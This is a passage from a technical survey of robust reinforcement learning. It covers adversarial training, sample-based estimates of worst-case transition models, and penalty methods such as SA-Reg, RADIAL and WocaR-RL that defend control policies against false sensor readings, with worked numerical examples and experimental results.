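A variant called the policy adversarial actor-director, or PA-AD, takes advantage of that difference. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, credit it to Sun and colleagues (2021) and describe its two parts. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning which way to push the agent's choice of action, and an "actor" then computes a false reading that pushes it that way. Only the director has to plan ahead, and its action space is about as large as the agent's, so the method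 can handle Atari games.

In principle, this split doesn't weaken the adversary if the agent has no memory. A false reading can then affect the future only through the action it causes, so choosing the most harmful achievable change in the action is as effective as choosing the reading directly. In practice, the actor's computation is approximate. If the agent has memory, a false reading may also affect its later decisions, which the director's choice of action doesn't capture.

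### Adversaries that are too weak

Even a weak adversary gives an upper bound on the robust value, because the true worst case is at least as bad. Any error from an incomplete search therefore makes the agent look more robust than it is.

A weak attack can make an agent look far more robust than it is. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary half-cheetah agent whose undisturbed return was 7,117, using the same ε of 0.15 for every attack. Random noise lowered its return to 5,486, and the strongest earlier attack lowered it to 489. Their learned adversary made the robot run backwards, for a return of −660.

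Training against a weak adversary can make an agent less robust to a stronger one. One hopper agent learned to withstand an older attack, which uses the critic to choose false observations. That kind of attack barely reduced its return, from 2,755 to 2,681, but a learned adversary reduced it to 291, less than half the return of an ordinary PPO agent under the same kind of attack.

The learned adversary is also not always the worst case. Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 adversaries against each agent, with different settings, and kept the most damaging. On their most robust half-cheetah agent, the strongest of these adversaries reduced the return to 5,058, but an older attack reduced it to 4,806. The theorem about the worst attack requires solving the adversary's decision process exactly, and a trained network gives only a local solution.

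Dong and colleagues train a group of adversaries from different starting points, which improves the odds that at least one search ends near the true minimum of the agent's return. In each round, their method estimates the agent's return against every adversary and updates only the k most damaging. It then ranks the group again and trains the agent on experience with the k that are now most damaging.

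Dong and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about fixed groups of adversaries, and conclude that about 1/ε sufficiently different adversaries are enough to approximate the worst case to within ε. But the theorem only gives a minimum size for such a group, so it doesn't show that 1/ε adversaries are enough. In general, covering the possible settings of d weights at a spacing of ε takes about (1/ε)^d adversaries. With 20 weights and a spacing of 0.1, that is 10²⁰. They accept that such a group would be intractable to construct, so they train their adversaries instead of fixing them in advance.

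Against newly trained adversaries, the policies from this method had a normalised return of 0.84 on the hopper, 0.52 on the half-cheetah and 0.68 on the walker. Policies from Pinto and colleagues' method, which uses a single adversary, had returns of 0.54, 0.19 and 0.34. Updating the whole group of adversaries in every round, instead of only the worst k, did much worse on the hopper.

Dong and colleagues also average over the worst k adversaries to keep one implausible disturbance from dominating training. The averaging reduces pessimism only if the adversaries get stuck in different local minima. If every adversary found the global minimum, all k would be equally damaging, and their average would equal the worst case.

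### Adversaries that are too strong

Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the agent from completing the task. If an adversary on the hillside could cause a fall on both the ledge and the detour, every policy would earn −100 and the agent would have no gradient to follow.

Less extreme adversaries can also waste training time. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, recorded the states that a simulated walker visited during ordinary adversarial training. In many of them, the walker had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed, so the agent was collecting a lot of experience of having fallen over and comparatively little of running.

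The adversary therefore receives a lower reward whenever the agent is already in a risky state. Its reward is −(r + R(s)), where R(s) is a risk score that rises when, for example, the torso drops below a threshold. In a test on the walker, weakening attacks in risky states gave higher and steadier returns than ignoring the risk. Strengthening attacks in those states badly destabilised training.

The full method also penalises disagreement between the agent's two critics. The learning algorithm uses the lower of their estimates, so when attacks make the estimates diverge, the agent underestimates the value of its actions. Against newly trained adversaries, the method had an average return of 300 on the walker. The method it extends, which makes the adversary more effective as training goes on, had 254, and Pinto and colleagues' method had 258. With five seeds and standard deviations near 50,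 this is weak evidence of an advantage. On the hopper, the standard deviation was as large as the average.

With the risk score, engineers have to decide what counts as risky for each robot. The adversary also no longer minimises the agent's return, so the simple gradient from the envelope theorem isn't exact even if the inner search succeeds.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, directly limit the damage an attack can do. In their example, an agent can cross a narrow bridge. If there is another route, attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to avoid it. If the bridge is the only way across, blinding the agent there makes the task impossible, however much the agent trains. A fixed limit on the size of attacks doesn't account for this difference.

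Their rule permits an attack at a given state and action only if an agent that had adapted to it could still get a return of at least

worst case + α · (undisturbed value − worst case)

With α = 0, every attack in the uncertainty set is allowed. With α = 1, only attacks that don't reduce an adapted agent's return are allowed. On the hillside, the ledge is worth 7.8 in the nominal model and 4.5 in the worst case. At α = 0.3, the strongest permitted attack reduces the ledge's value to 5.49, so the agent takes the detour, which is worth 6. At α = 0.6, the ledge is still worth 6.48 under the strongest permitted attack, so the agent takes it. The agent's choice changes at about α = 0.45. Raising α therefore makes training easier partly by requiring less robustness.

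Giving up some robustness can be sensible. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a fully robust agent is so cautious that it never goes to the goal, while an agent trained with α = 0.3 does.

Neural networks can't compute these values exactly, so Schott and colleagues train an extra critic to predict the return after an attack of a given size. At each step, the algorithm tries 40 sizes and finds the largest whose predicted return stays above the threshold. It then draws the attack size at random from a distribution based on that limit, so the critic also sees other sizes. The critic predicts returns for a slowly updated copy of the agent, because the best response to each attack is unknown.

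Schott and colleagues tested this on the half-cheetah, with attacks on observations and three seeds. Agents trained at one fixed attack size did well at that size and poorly at others. Drawing the size uniformly at random made agents robust to a wider range of sizes. The adaptive method did better still, both without an attack and at every attack size tested, with the best results at α = 0.6. They leave attacks on the dynamics to future work.

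### Using the agent's critic as the adversary

The trainer may not need a second learner to produce false readings. The critic already estimates what each action is worth in the true state, so an algorithm can search for a reading that leads the agent to an action with a low estimate.

Nakanishi and colleagues (2024) soften this worst case. They start from a distribution of plausible sensor noise, such as a Gaussian, and penalise the adversary for departing from it. If KL divergence measures the departure, the best attack multiplies the probability of each reading by exp(−Q/τ), where Q is the critic's estimate for the resulting action and τ is a temperature. This is the same reweighting as in a KL ball, applied to readings instead of next states.

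The algorithm approximates it by drawing a few readings from the noise and choosing one with these weights. Suppose three equally likely readings lead to actions worth 10, 6 and 0, and the temperature τ is 5. The algorithm then picks the most harmful reading about 70 per cent of the time and the least harmful about 9 per cent. A very high temperature gives ordinary noise, and a very low one always selects the worst draw. The algorithm recomputes the attack from the current agent and critic, so it needs no extra simulator steps and works with stored experience.

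A critic trained without attacks would not account for the harm that later false readings do. Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) therefore update the critic as if the attacks will continue. They prove that, for a fixed agent, the adversary's best value is the negative of the agent's, so a separate value function for the adversary would only duplicate the critic. They call their method virtual alternative training because the adversary has no reinforcement learning process of its own.

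The search for a harmful reading can still fail. Nakanishi and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled approximation is biased and can vary a lot when there are few draws or the worst readings are rare under the assumed noise. When a reading contains 111 numbers, a few random draws are unlikely to land near the most harmful reading, so the adversary may again be too weak.

The shortcut also depends on what the adversary can disturb. A false reading causes harm by changing the agent's actions, and the critic already estimates the value of those. A push on the torso isn't one of the agent's actions, so an ordinary critic can't estimate how much harm it would do.

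## Estimating the worst case from ordinary samples

For some uncertainty sets, an algorithm can calculate the worst case from next states drawn from the nominal model. This is an exception to Premise 4, that practical robust training must solve a bi-level problem, usually by training an adversary. The calculation is difficult because a single draw gives no information about the other possible outcomes, as in the earlier example of the KL ball around one sample. Researchers have dealt with this by choosing a more convenient uncertainty set, training a network to supply the missing information, or changing which next state the agent learns from.

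### Two draws instead of one

Zhou and colleagues start from a calculation that is easy to do with samples and let it define the uncertainty set. With their double-sampling set, the update shifts a weight δ from the better of two draws, s₁ and s₂, to the worse one, which gives the target

r + γ · [ ½(V(s₁) + V(s₂)) − δ · |V(s₁) − V(s₂)| ]

If the two draws are worth 10 and 0 and δ is 0.1, the bracket equals 4 instead of 5. If both draws are worth the same, the update is the ordinary one. After the update, the agent continues from either draw with equal probability, so the states it visits still follow the nominal model.

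The uncertainty set contains every transition model that draws two states from the nominal model and then picks one of them, each with a probability between 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ. These probabilities may depend on the pair. Averaging the bracket over many pairs therefore gives the exact worst case over this set, without the bias that comes from building a KL ball around two draws. The method also works with more than two draws, but Zhou and colleagues use two to keep training about as fast as ordinary PPO.

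Using only two draws limits how pessimistic the update can be. At the largest radius, δ = 0.5, the update always uses the worse draw. In the hillside example, the simulator's slip probability is 0.02, so the worse of two draws is a slip with probability 0.0396. That is still below the 0.05 that the designers feared, and reaching 0.05 would take at least three draws. At δ = 1/6, the radius in the paper's simulations, the slip probability rises only to about 0.0265. The agent still prefers the ledge, which is then worth 7.1, to the detour.

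### A penalty on the weights

Zhou and colleagues also propose a set that needs only one draw. It uses an integral probability metric, which compares two distributions by finding the function in a chosen class whose average differs most between them. Their class consists of weighted sums of the features, with weight vectors of length at most 1. The set therefore contains every model whose average next-state features lie within δ of the nominal average.

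Suppose the value function is 20 + 3 × speed + 4 × height, and δ is 0.1. The most harmful permitted change lowers the average speed by 0.06 and the average height by 0.08, which reduces the value by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. In general,

worst case = nominal average − δ · ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector without its constant term, here 5. One draw gives an unbiased estimate of the nominal average, and the penalty needs no draws at all. The formula ignores the rule that probabilities can't be negative. This makes no difference if δ is small and every next state has a positive nominal probability.

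The penalty is the same for every state and action. In a task that never ends, with linear features, subtracting it from every target lowers only the constant term of the fitted value function. Comparisons between actions stay the same, so the method learns the same policy as ordinary training and only estimates a lower value for it. If episodes can end, the penalty acts as a small negative reward at every step.

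When Zhou and colleagues use neural networks, they penalise all the weights except the final constant. Neither the convergence guarantee nor the link to an uncertainty set still holds. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones, doubling the weights and constants of one layer and halving the weights of the next changes the penalty but leaves every output the same. The same value function can therefore have several "worst cases", which is impossible for a real uncertainty set.

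### Simulated robots and a real one

In robust natural actor-critic, the algorithm Zhou and colleagues build around these sets, the critic can fit either robust target. The actor's exact gradient weights each state by how often the agent would visit it under the worst model, but we can't measure those frequencies in a simulator of the nominal model. The actor therefore fits robust action values on the states the agent visits in the simulator and adjusts the policy to favour actions with higher values.

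With linear features, and radii small enough to make the critic's update a contraction, the policy approaches the best robust policy up to the approximation error. The number of samples needed to get within ε grows as 1/ε² if the step sizes increase during training and as 1/ε³ if they are constant. Zhou and colleagues prefer constant step sizes in practice.

For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues put the robust targets into PPO and train agents on the simulated hopper, walker and half-cheetah. They then stiffen a joint or weaken the motors. Across 30 training runs, the robust agents' returns fell more slowly than those of ordinary PPO as the changes grew. In undisturbed conditions, double sampling lowered returns slightly, while the weight penalty did not lower them and sometimes raised them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that regularising the weights may help the network to train. This could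 also account for some of the robustness, given that the radius was only 0.00001.

Soft actor-critic (SAC), a non-robust algorithm, performed about as well as the robust agents when gravity changed on the hopper, but not when a leg joint became stiffer. On the half-cheetah, its return was above 14,000, while every PPO-based agent stayed below 3,000. A policy that loses little return when conditions change can still be much worse than one that starts with a far higher return, so the choice of base algorithm may matter more than the robust target.

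Zhou and colleagues also tested a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that drives at a constant speed while the policy controls its steering. Steering commands ranged from −2 to 2, and the double-sampling agent was trained with random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 added to them. In the test, the noise was between 1 and 1.5, always in the same direction. The double-sampling agent reached the target in every run, as did the weight-penalty agent, which was trained without noise. An older method that adds noise to actions succeeded in 67.5 per cent of runs, training with randomised dynamics succeeded in 9 per cent, and ordinary PPO never succeeded.

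The differences are large, but the theory doesn't explain the double-sampling result. The theory's uncertainty set only reweights outcomes that the training noise can produce, and that noise never exceeds 0.5, so the test conditions were outside the set.

### One network for all the dual variables

Double sampling needs a simulator that can return to the same state and sample another transition from it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) removes this requirement with robust fitted Q-iteration, which learns only from a fixed dataset of past transitions.

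They use a total variation ball of radius ρ. They also assume non-negative rewards and a fail state, worth 0, from which the agent can't escape, such as a robot lying on its back. This makes 0 the lowest possible value, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for it. The worst-case average is then

max over η of [ (1 − ρ)η − E(η − V(s′))₊ ]

where E is the nominal average and x₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. In the earlier example, the next states are worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With ρ = 0.1, the best η is 10, and the formula gives 9 − (0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 10) = 6.4. This matches the result of moving a tenth of the probability by hand.

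The best η is a threshold that separates the most valuable ρ share of outcomes from the rest. Each state and action has its own threshold, just as each needs its own λ in a KL ball. Panaganti and colleagues replace all these numbers with one function g(s, a), a small neural network, and train it to minimise the dataset average of

(g(s, a) − V(s′))₊ − (1 − ρ) · g(s, a)

This is a form of quantile regression, a standard way to predict, for example, the level that a quantity will exceed one time in ten. For a fixed g, every recorded transition gives an unbiased estimate of the loss. The network also shares information between similar states, so no exact state has to appear twice. Each round has three steps:

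1. Train g using the current value function.
2. For each transition, compute the target r + γ[(1 − ρ)g(s, a) − (g(s, a) − V(s′))₊].
3. Fit new action values to these targets by least squares.

A wrong threshold makes the average target too low, because the correct one maximises the formula, whereas a weak adversary makes the target too high. If g memorises the dataset, it equals V(s′) for each transition, and the target becomes r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′). In the example, this gives an average of 6.66 before discounting, the same biased result as a ball around a single draw.

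The approach also works for KL balls. Their usual formula has an average inside a logarithm, but an equivalent formula with two dual variables moves the average outside, so single transitions again give unbiased estimates of the loss. Ghosh and colleagues use learned dual functions this way for general f-divergence balls. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) reports that larger dual networks had smaller approximation errors. Its experiments use only total variation, where the network's answers can be checked against a closed formula for the worst case.

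Panaganti and colleagues prove that their policy comes close to the best robust policy if the data cover everything that any policy would visit under the nominal model, robust updates keep value functions close to the chosen function class, and the class for g contains good thresholds. The number of samples their bound requires grows as 1/(ρε)². This number grows without limit as ρ shrinks, even though the problem approaches ordinary learning, so the bound must be loose for small uncertainty sets.

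In tests over 20 training runs, the method often kept its return where ordinary fitted Q-iteration lost much of it:

| Task | Change after training | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Foot joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | about 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper | Joint damping changed by 30% | about 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-cheetah | Joint stiffness changed by over 50% | 4,300 | about 5,500 |

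On a cart-pole task, its return was 75 per cent higher when disturbances affected 40 per cent of actions. The difference was small when the hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness changed, or the half-cheetah's damping or friction. Panaganti and colleagues suggest that the dataset may have contained too little information about those changes.

These results are hard to interpret because the simulators are deterministic. Each action has one possible next state, so the best threshold is that state's value. The target is then r + γ(1 − ρ)V(s′), which is an ordinary update with a lower discount factor. On the hopper and cart-pole, ρ = 0.5 performed best in a grid search. With γ = 0.99, the effective discount factor is 0.495, whereas the ordinary method used 0.99. At 0.495, a reward five steps away counts for about 3 per cent as much as an immediate one. The gains may come from this shorter horizon,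 or from errors in g, rather than from preparing for other transition models. Running the ordinary method with a discount factor of 0.495 would help to tell these explanations apart.

### Redirecting the best outcomes

The same threshold can produce a worst-case sample directly. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiao and Li, 2025; revised October 2026) does this for tabular Q-learning with a total variation ball of radius σ. When the agent reaches a next state, the algorithm compares that state's value with the threshold. The update uses the state as it is if its value is lower, and the lowest-valued state in the table if its value is higher. If the value equals the threshold, the algorithm makes this replacement with just enough probability to bring the total probability moved to σ.

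With next states worth 10, 6 and 0 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is 10. The algorithm keeps the states worth 6 and 0 and replaces the state worth 10 one time in five. This moves 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of the probability, and the average is exactly 6.4. A ball around a single draw gave 6.66 because it took a tenth of the probability from every draw, including the bad ones. The replacement affects only the update. The agent continues from the state it actually reached, so all the data comes from one unbroken run.

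The thresholds are unknown at first, and they change as the values change. Jiao and Li therefore divide training into stages. In each stage, the algorithm freezes the latest value function and estimates its thresholds by repeatedly halving an interval. Meanwhile, it updates the action values with the previous frozen function, whose thresholds it has already estimated. The algorithm stores a few numbers for each state-action pair instead of a full transition model. For 500 states and 10 actions, it stores a few tens of thousands of numbers instead of 2.5 million.

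Ignoring logarithmic factors and the time the run takes to forget its starting point, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the correct values grows as

1 / [ μ · ε² · (1 − γ)³ · max(1 − γ, σ) ]

where μ is the share of time the agent spends on its rarest state-action pair. The corresponding bound for ordinary Q-learning has 1 − γ in place of the maximum. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the robust bound is therefore ten times smaller. From any state, the worst model can send the agent to the lowest-valued state with probability σ, which limits how much the values of different states can differ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the range shrinks from about 100 to about 10, and numbers in a narrower range take fewer samples to estimate.

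This result weakens premise 2's claim that the worst case is hard to estimate from samples, but only for tabular problems. In a continuous state space, the rarest state-action pair has a share of zero, so the bound gives no guarantee. A neural network version would also need to know the lowest value of any state. Jiao and Li leave other uncertainty sets to future work because their construction depends on total variation.

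### Training inside the estimated worst case

Wang and colleagues let the agent live in the worst case instead of changing its update. Their method, EWoK, is named after the "estimated worst kernel", kernel being another word for transition model. It relies on the exponential reweighting that produces the worst distribution p in a KL ball around the nominal distribution q. To derive it, we can attach a multiplier κ to the limit on the divergence and a multiplier μ to the rule that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to p(s′) to zero gives

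V(s′) + κ · [ log(p(s′)/q(s′)) + 1 ] + μ = 0

and therefore

p(s′) = q(s′) · exp( −(V(s′) − ω)/κ )

where κ plays the part of λ in the earlier KL formula, and ω combines the constants and marks the value below which a state becomes more likely. To get the worst model for a whole policy, V has to be the policy's robust value function.

At each step of training, EWoK does the following:

1. The agent chooses an action.
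2. The simulator draws N possible next states from the nominal model.
3. The algorithm picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(−V(s′)/κ), using the current value estimates.
4. The agent continues from that state, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns from the step.

The constant ω cancels in step 3 because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, so the engineer only has to choose κ and N. With N = 2, κ = 5 and sampled states worth 10 and 0, the weights are exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 and 1, so the agent goes to the worse state with probability 1/1.135, or about 0.88.

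With few draws, the method is less pessimistic than the formula. Suppose states worth 10 and 0 are equally likely under the nominal model. For κ = 5, the exact worst model gives the bad state a probability of 0.88. With two draws, both states are good a quarter of the time, and the bad state's overall probability is only 0.69. With ten draws, it is 0.86.

Using the same κ everywhere also makes the size of the uncertainty set vary from state to state. In this example, κ = 5 corresponds to a KL radius of about 0.33. If the two states were worth 1 and 0, the same κ would correspond to a radius of about 0.005. The agent therefore prepares for much larger model errors where the possible next states differ more in value. This may be sensible, but the theory assumes a fixed radius. Wang and colleagues prove that the values under the estimated model approach the robust values, with the error shrinking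 by a factor of γ per round. The proof assumes a fixed policy, exact evaluation in each round, and the correct κ for every state and action.

Unlike methods that only change the target, EWoK has the agent visit states in the proportions the estimated worst model produces, so data and updates come from the same model. This removes the mismatch that causes divergence in the two-state example, at least for algorithms that learn only from fresh data. SAC and TD3, which Wang and colleagues use on the larger tasks, also learn from stored steps that were chosen using earlier value estimates.

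In a cliff-walking grid, the best policy for the nominal model follows the edge despite a small risk of falling. EWoK with Q-learning found a policy that stays away from the edge and closely resembles the robust policy calculated from the known probabilities. On cart-pole, EWoK outperformed both ordinary training and domain randomisation when the noise, masses, pole length or gravity differed from their nominal values. Wang and colleagues trained a separate domain-randomised agent for each physical parameter, varying that parameter during training, but trained EWoK only once, in the nominal environment.

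On simulated walkers that had to stand, walk or run, EWoK generally lost less return than ordinary SAC and TD3 when a constant bias disturbed the actions or when the joints and limbs changed. On the running task, its return in the nominal environment was lower than theirs. Smaller values of κ improved returns in disturbed conditions, although a very small κ can make the agent too cautious. Using very few draws gave little benefit, but increasing the number of draws, N, did not always help.

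Training on the walkers took about 6 hours instead of 5 with SAC, and 7 instead of 6 with TD3, an increase of 17 to 20 per cent. This is far less than the doubling that Andam and colleagues estimate for a second agent. A slower simulator would increase the extra time, because each step needs ten draws.

### What these sets leave out

None of these methods trains an adversary, so the "must" in premise 4 is too strong. What they demand instead varies:

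| Method | Draws from the same state | Extra quantities to learn | Effect when the simulator is deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double sampling | 2 or more | None | Same as ordinary training |
| Weight penalty | 1 | None | Same penalty everywhere |
| Robust fitted Q-iteration | 1 | Threshold network | Shorter discount |
| Jiao and Li's Q-learning | 1 | Thresholds and probabilities | Shorter discount, plus a constant |
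| EWoK | 10 or 15 in tests | None | Same as ordinary training |

Repeated draws are easy in MuJoCo, which can return to any state, but impossible on a physical robot. Wang and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest drawing next states from a learned model of the environment instead, though errors in that model would also affect the estimated worst case.

Deterministic environments are a more basic problem. When only one next state is possible, a KL ball again contains no other, and EWoK and double sampling choose between identical draws. Zhou and colleagues therefore disturb the motors by up to 0.005, and Wang and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the walkers' actions. The worst case then depends on the added noise. Doubling the noise enlarges the uncertainty set even if δ or κ stays the same, and the set never includes an outcome that the noise can't produce.

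Most of the tests involve other kinds of change, such as a stiffer joint or longer thigh, which can move the robot to states that the training noise would never produce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such changes don't fit their KL assumption, and include them to see whether the method works more widely. It often does, perhaps because a policy that avoids situations where a little noise does harm also tolerates other small errors. But this is an experimental finding, and the returns in these tests don't measure the robust value that the theorems describe. An engineer worried about friction also can't translate that concern directly into a value of δ, ρ or κ, because these settings limit how far the next-state distribution may shift, whatever the cause.

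## Penalty terms that replace an observation adversary

False sensor readings are a second exception to premise 4. A false reading can do harm only through the agent's own policy network, and the trainer knows every weight in that network. The trainer can therefore calculate how far any reading within ε of the truth could move the network's output, and add a penalty for this movement to the training loss. This takes no adversary and no extra simulator steps. But the calculation covers the output at a single moment, while the damage adds up over a whole run.

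### Bounding the output for every possible reading

Computing the exact range of outputs is impractical for a large network, because each unit may switch on or off as the reading changes, which creates too many combinations to check. Convex relaxation methods instead compute a range that always contains every output the network could produce, but may also contain outputs that no reading would cause.

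The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. Suppose the true reading is x = 1, ε is 0.1, and the network has two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1), h₂ = max(0, x), output = h₁ − h₂

1. The reading lies between 0.9 and 1.1.
2. So h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂ between 0.9 and 1.1.
3. The lowest possible output is 0.8 − 1.1 = −0.3, and the highest is 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

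In fact both units stay on for all these readings, so the output is x − 1 and lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The computed interval is three times too wide. Its lower end combines the value of h₁ at x = 0.9 with the value of h₂ at x = 1.1, although x can't have both values at once.

The CROWN method avoids this error by bounding each unit with straight-line functions of the reading instead of fixed numbers. In the example, the lines combine to x − 1, which gives the exact range. CROWN loses accuracy only at units that may be on or off. If a unit's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, its output bends at zero, and CROWN bounds it with one line above and one below. The upper line equals 0.5 at the bend, where the true output is 0.

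The slack in IBP grows quickly with depth. Suppose each layer has 64 inputs and every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 at random. Each layer then makes the intervals 6.4 times as wide, although many of the changes cancel in the real network. If we ignore the activation functions, the interval is about ten times too wide after two layers and about eighty times too wide after three. Observations with more numbers add to the problem. With weights of equal size, the value of a unit that takes the ant's 111 numbers as input can change 6.5 times as much as that of a unit that takes the half-cheetah's 17. This larger range is real rather than slack, but it passes wider intervals to the next layer, where more units could then be either on or off.

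IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. CROWN works back to the input from each layer, so the number of steps grows with the square of the depth, and it has to store linear bounds for every unit. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, use IBP because it takes less computation. They point out that loose bounds have worked well in training image classifiers, even where the same bounds were of little use on a network trained without them. Training with the bounds can tighten them, because it changes the weights.

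### Penalising any change in the action

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned to penalties after finding that simply adding attacked states to the training data either made training unstable or gave little protection against strong attacks. Their penalty, now usually called SA-Reg, is

average over visited states s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) ) ]

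where B(s) is the set of readings the agent might receive in state s, as in the state-adversarial decision process. The trainer multiplies this by a weight and adds it to the ordinary loss.

Policies for simulated robots usually draw each action from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ. The KL divergence for each component of the action is then (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))²/(2σ²), which is largest at whichever end of the output range is further from μ(s). If the small network above produces the mean and σ is 0.5, IBP gives a penalty of 0.18, while the true worst case is 0.02. The penalty is nine times too large because the IBP interval is three times too wide and the difference in means is squared.

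The trainer can instead search for the worst reading by following the gradient, which tends to underestimate the worst case. If the search starts at the true reading, it needs some random noise to get moving, because the divergence is at its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Andam and colleagues found that the original SA-Reg code scaled this noise down so much early in training that the search hardly left its starting point. Most later codebases built on that code and inherited the bug.

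SA-Reg penalises changes of action whether or not they are harmful. A policy that ignores its observations has a penalty of zero. In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues show that such a policy, acting at random, does better under attack than the policy that is optimal when there is no attack. A policy that ignores its observations would be useless on most real tasks, so the choice of penalty weight matters a great deal.

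### Penalising changes that cost something

RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, takes the value of each action into account. For an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value Q, they compute bounds on every action's value and add up, over the alternatives y to the chosen action a,

[Q(a) − Q(y)] · max(0, upper bound of Q(y) − lower bound of Q(a) + margin)

counting only alternatives with a lower value than a. The margin is half the difference in value. Suppose the chosen action is worth 10, with a lower bound of 9. An alternative worth 6 with an upper bound of 8.5 adds 4 × (8.5 − 9 + 2) = 6 to the loss. Another worth 9.8 with an upper bound of 10.8 adds only 0.2 × (10.8 − 9 + 0.1) = 0.38, even though a false reading could easily make the agent switch to it, because switching would cost almost nothing.

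This version doesn't work for continuous actions, so with PPO, RADIAL bounds the loss instead. PPO makes an action more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. RADIAL computes the same loss, but with the lowest probability that any reading could give to an action with a positive advantage, and the highest for an action with a negative one. Suppose the policy's mean is 0, its standard deviation σ is 0.5, a false reading could move the mean anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3, and the agent took the action 0.2. The loss then uses 0.66 times the action's normal probability if its advantage is positive, and 1.08 times if it is negative.

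These advantages assume that the agent receives true readings from the next step on, so RADIAL, like SA-Reg, ignores how errors build up over time. Liang, Sun and colleagues, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate the problem with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Even if a penalty keeps each change of action small, a very small change on that route is enough to reach the bomb. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) argue in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that penalties of this kind make successful attacks rarer without making them less harmful.

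Liang and colleagues' tests on the Atari game RoadRunner support the first point. A RADIAL agent scored 44,675 without an attack and 38,576 under an attack that treats each frame separately. Under PA-AD, an attack that plans ahead, it scored 1,290.

### A value network for the worst case

The method of Liang and colleagues, published in 2022 and called WocaR-RL, adds a second critic that estimates the return under attack. They train it towards the target

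r + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of Q(s′, a′)

where A(s′) contains every action that a false reading in the next state could make the agent take. If the actions there have worst-case values of 10, 6 and 0, and a false reading could induce only the first two, the target is r + 6γ. The value of 6 already allows for false readings further along the run, so this critic accounts for damage that builds up. Liang and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction for a fixed policy.

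Convex relaxation supplies the set A(s′), which usually includes some actions that no permitted observation could induce. In theory, the estimate is therefore a lower bound on the true worst-case value, whereas a learned adversary gives an upper bound. In practice, the lower bound may not hold, because the critic is a neural network with errors and, for continuous actions, the minimum is only approximated with 50 steps of gradient descent.

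The policy then learns to prefer actions whose ordinary and worst-case values are both high. The full method also includes the SA-Reg penalty, with more weight on states where the best and worst actions differ greatly in value. In Pong, for example, this happens when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

WocaR-RL trains one more network than RADIAL and SA-Reg. Its strongest competitor in 2022 was PA-ATLA, which trains the agent in alternation with a learned PA-AD attacker. On the walker, WocaR-RL had a 20 per cent higher return than PA-ATLA under the strongest attack, with about half the training steps and half the time. On the ant, it took 32 per cent less time. On Atari games, it trained for about 18 hours, against 17 for RADIAL and 35 for SA-Reg. It also had the highest score on RoadRunner under PA-AD, 8,239, but this was less than a fifth of its score without an attack.

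### One kind of bound for all three

In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, connected the three methods. For each, they bound the gap between a policy's ordinary return J(π) and its return J(π_wc) under the worst attack by the method's own loss plus a penalty on the divergence between π and π_wc. For SA-Reg the divergence is the whole bound:

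J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ [2R / (1 − γ)²] · D

Here R is the largest size of any reward, and D is the average total variation distance between the normal and attacked action probabilities, over the states that the unattacked agent visits. The proof splits the gap into two parts:

1. The attacked agent takes different actions in the same states. This changes the expected reward by at most 2R·D per step, or 2R·D/(1 − γ) over a discounted run.
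2. Those actions lead it to different states. The proportions of time it spends in each state shift by an amount that grows with D/(1 − γ), and the resulting loss is at most 2γR·D/(1 − γ)².

The bound is the sum of the two parts. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 version omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the first part. The omission hardly matters in practice. At a discount of 0.99, the corrected constant is 20,000R instead of 19,802R.

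With rewards between −R and R, the returns of any two policies differ by at most 200R, so a bound with a constant of 20,000R is informative only if D is below 0.01. For a Gaussian policy, this means a false reading can move the mean by at most about 2.5 per cent of σ. In the small network above, a false reading could move it by up to 20 per cent of σ, and IBP would give an upper bound of 60 per cent.

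No proof could remove the factor of 1/(1 − γ)² in general, because some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a walker earns R per step while upright and −R per step after a fall, and never gets up. If false readings make it fall with probability 0.001 per step, the true gap is 18R, close to the bound of 20R. If the walker instead recovers at once, so that each mistake earns it −R for only one step, the gap is 0.2R and the bound, still 20R, is a hundred times too large.

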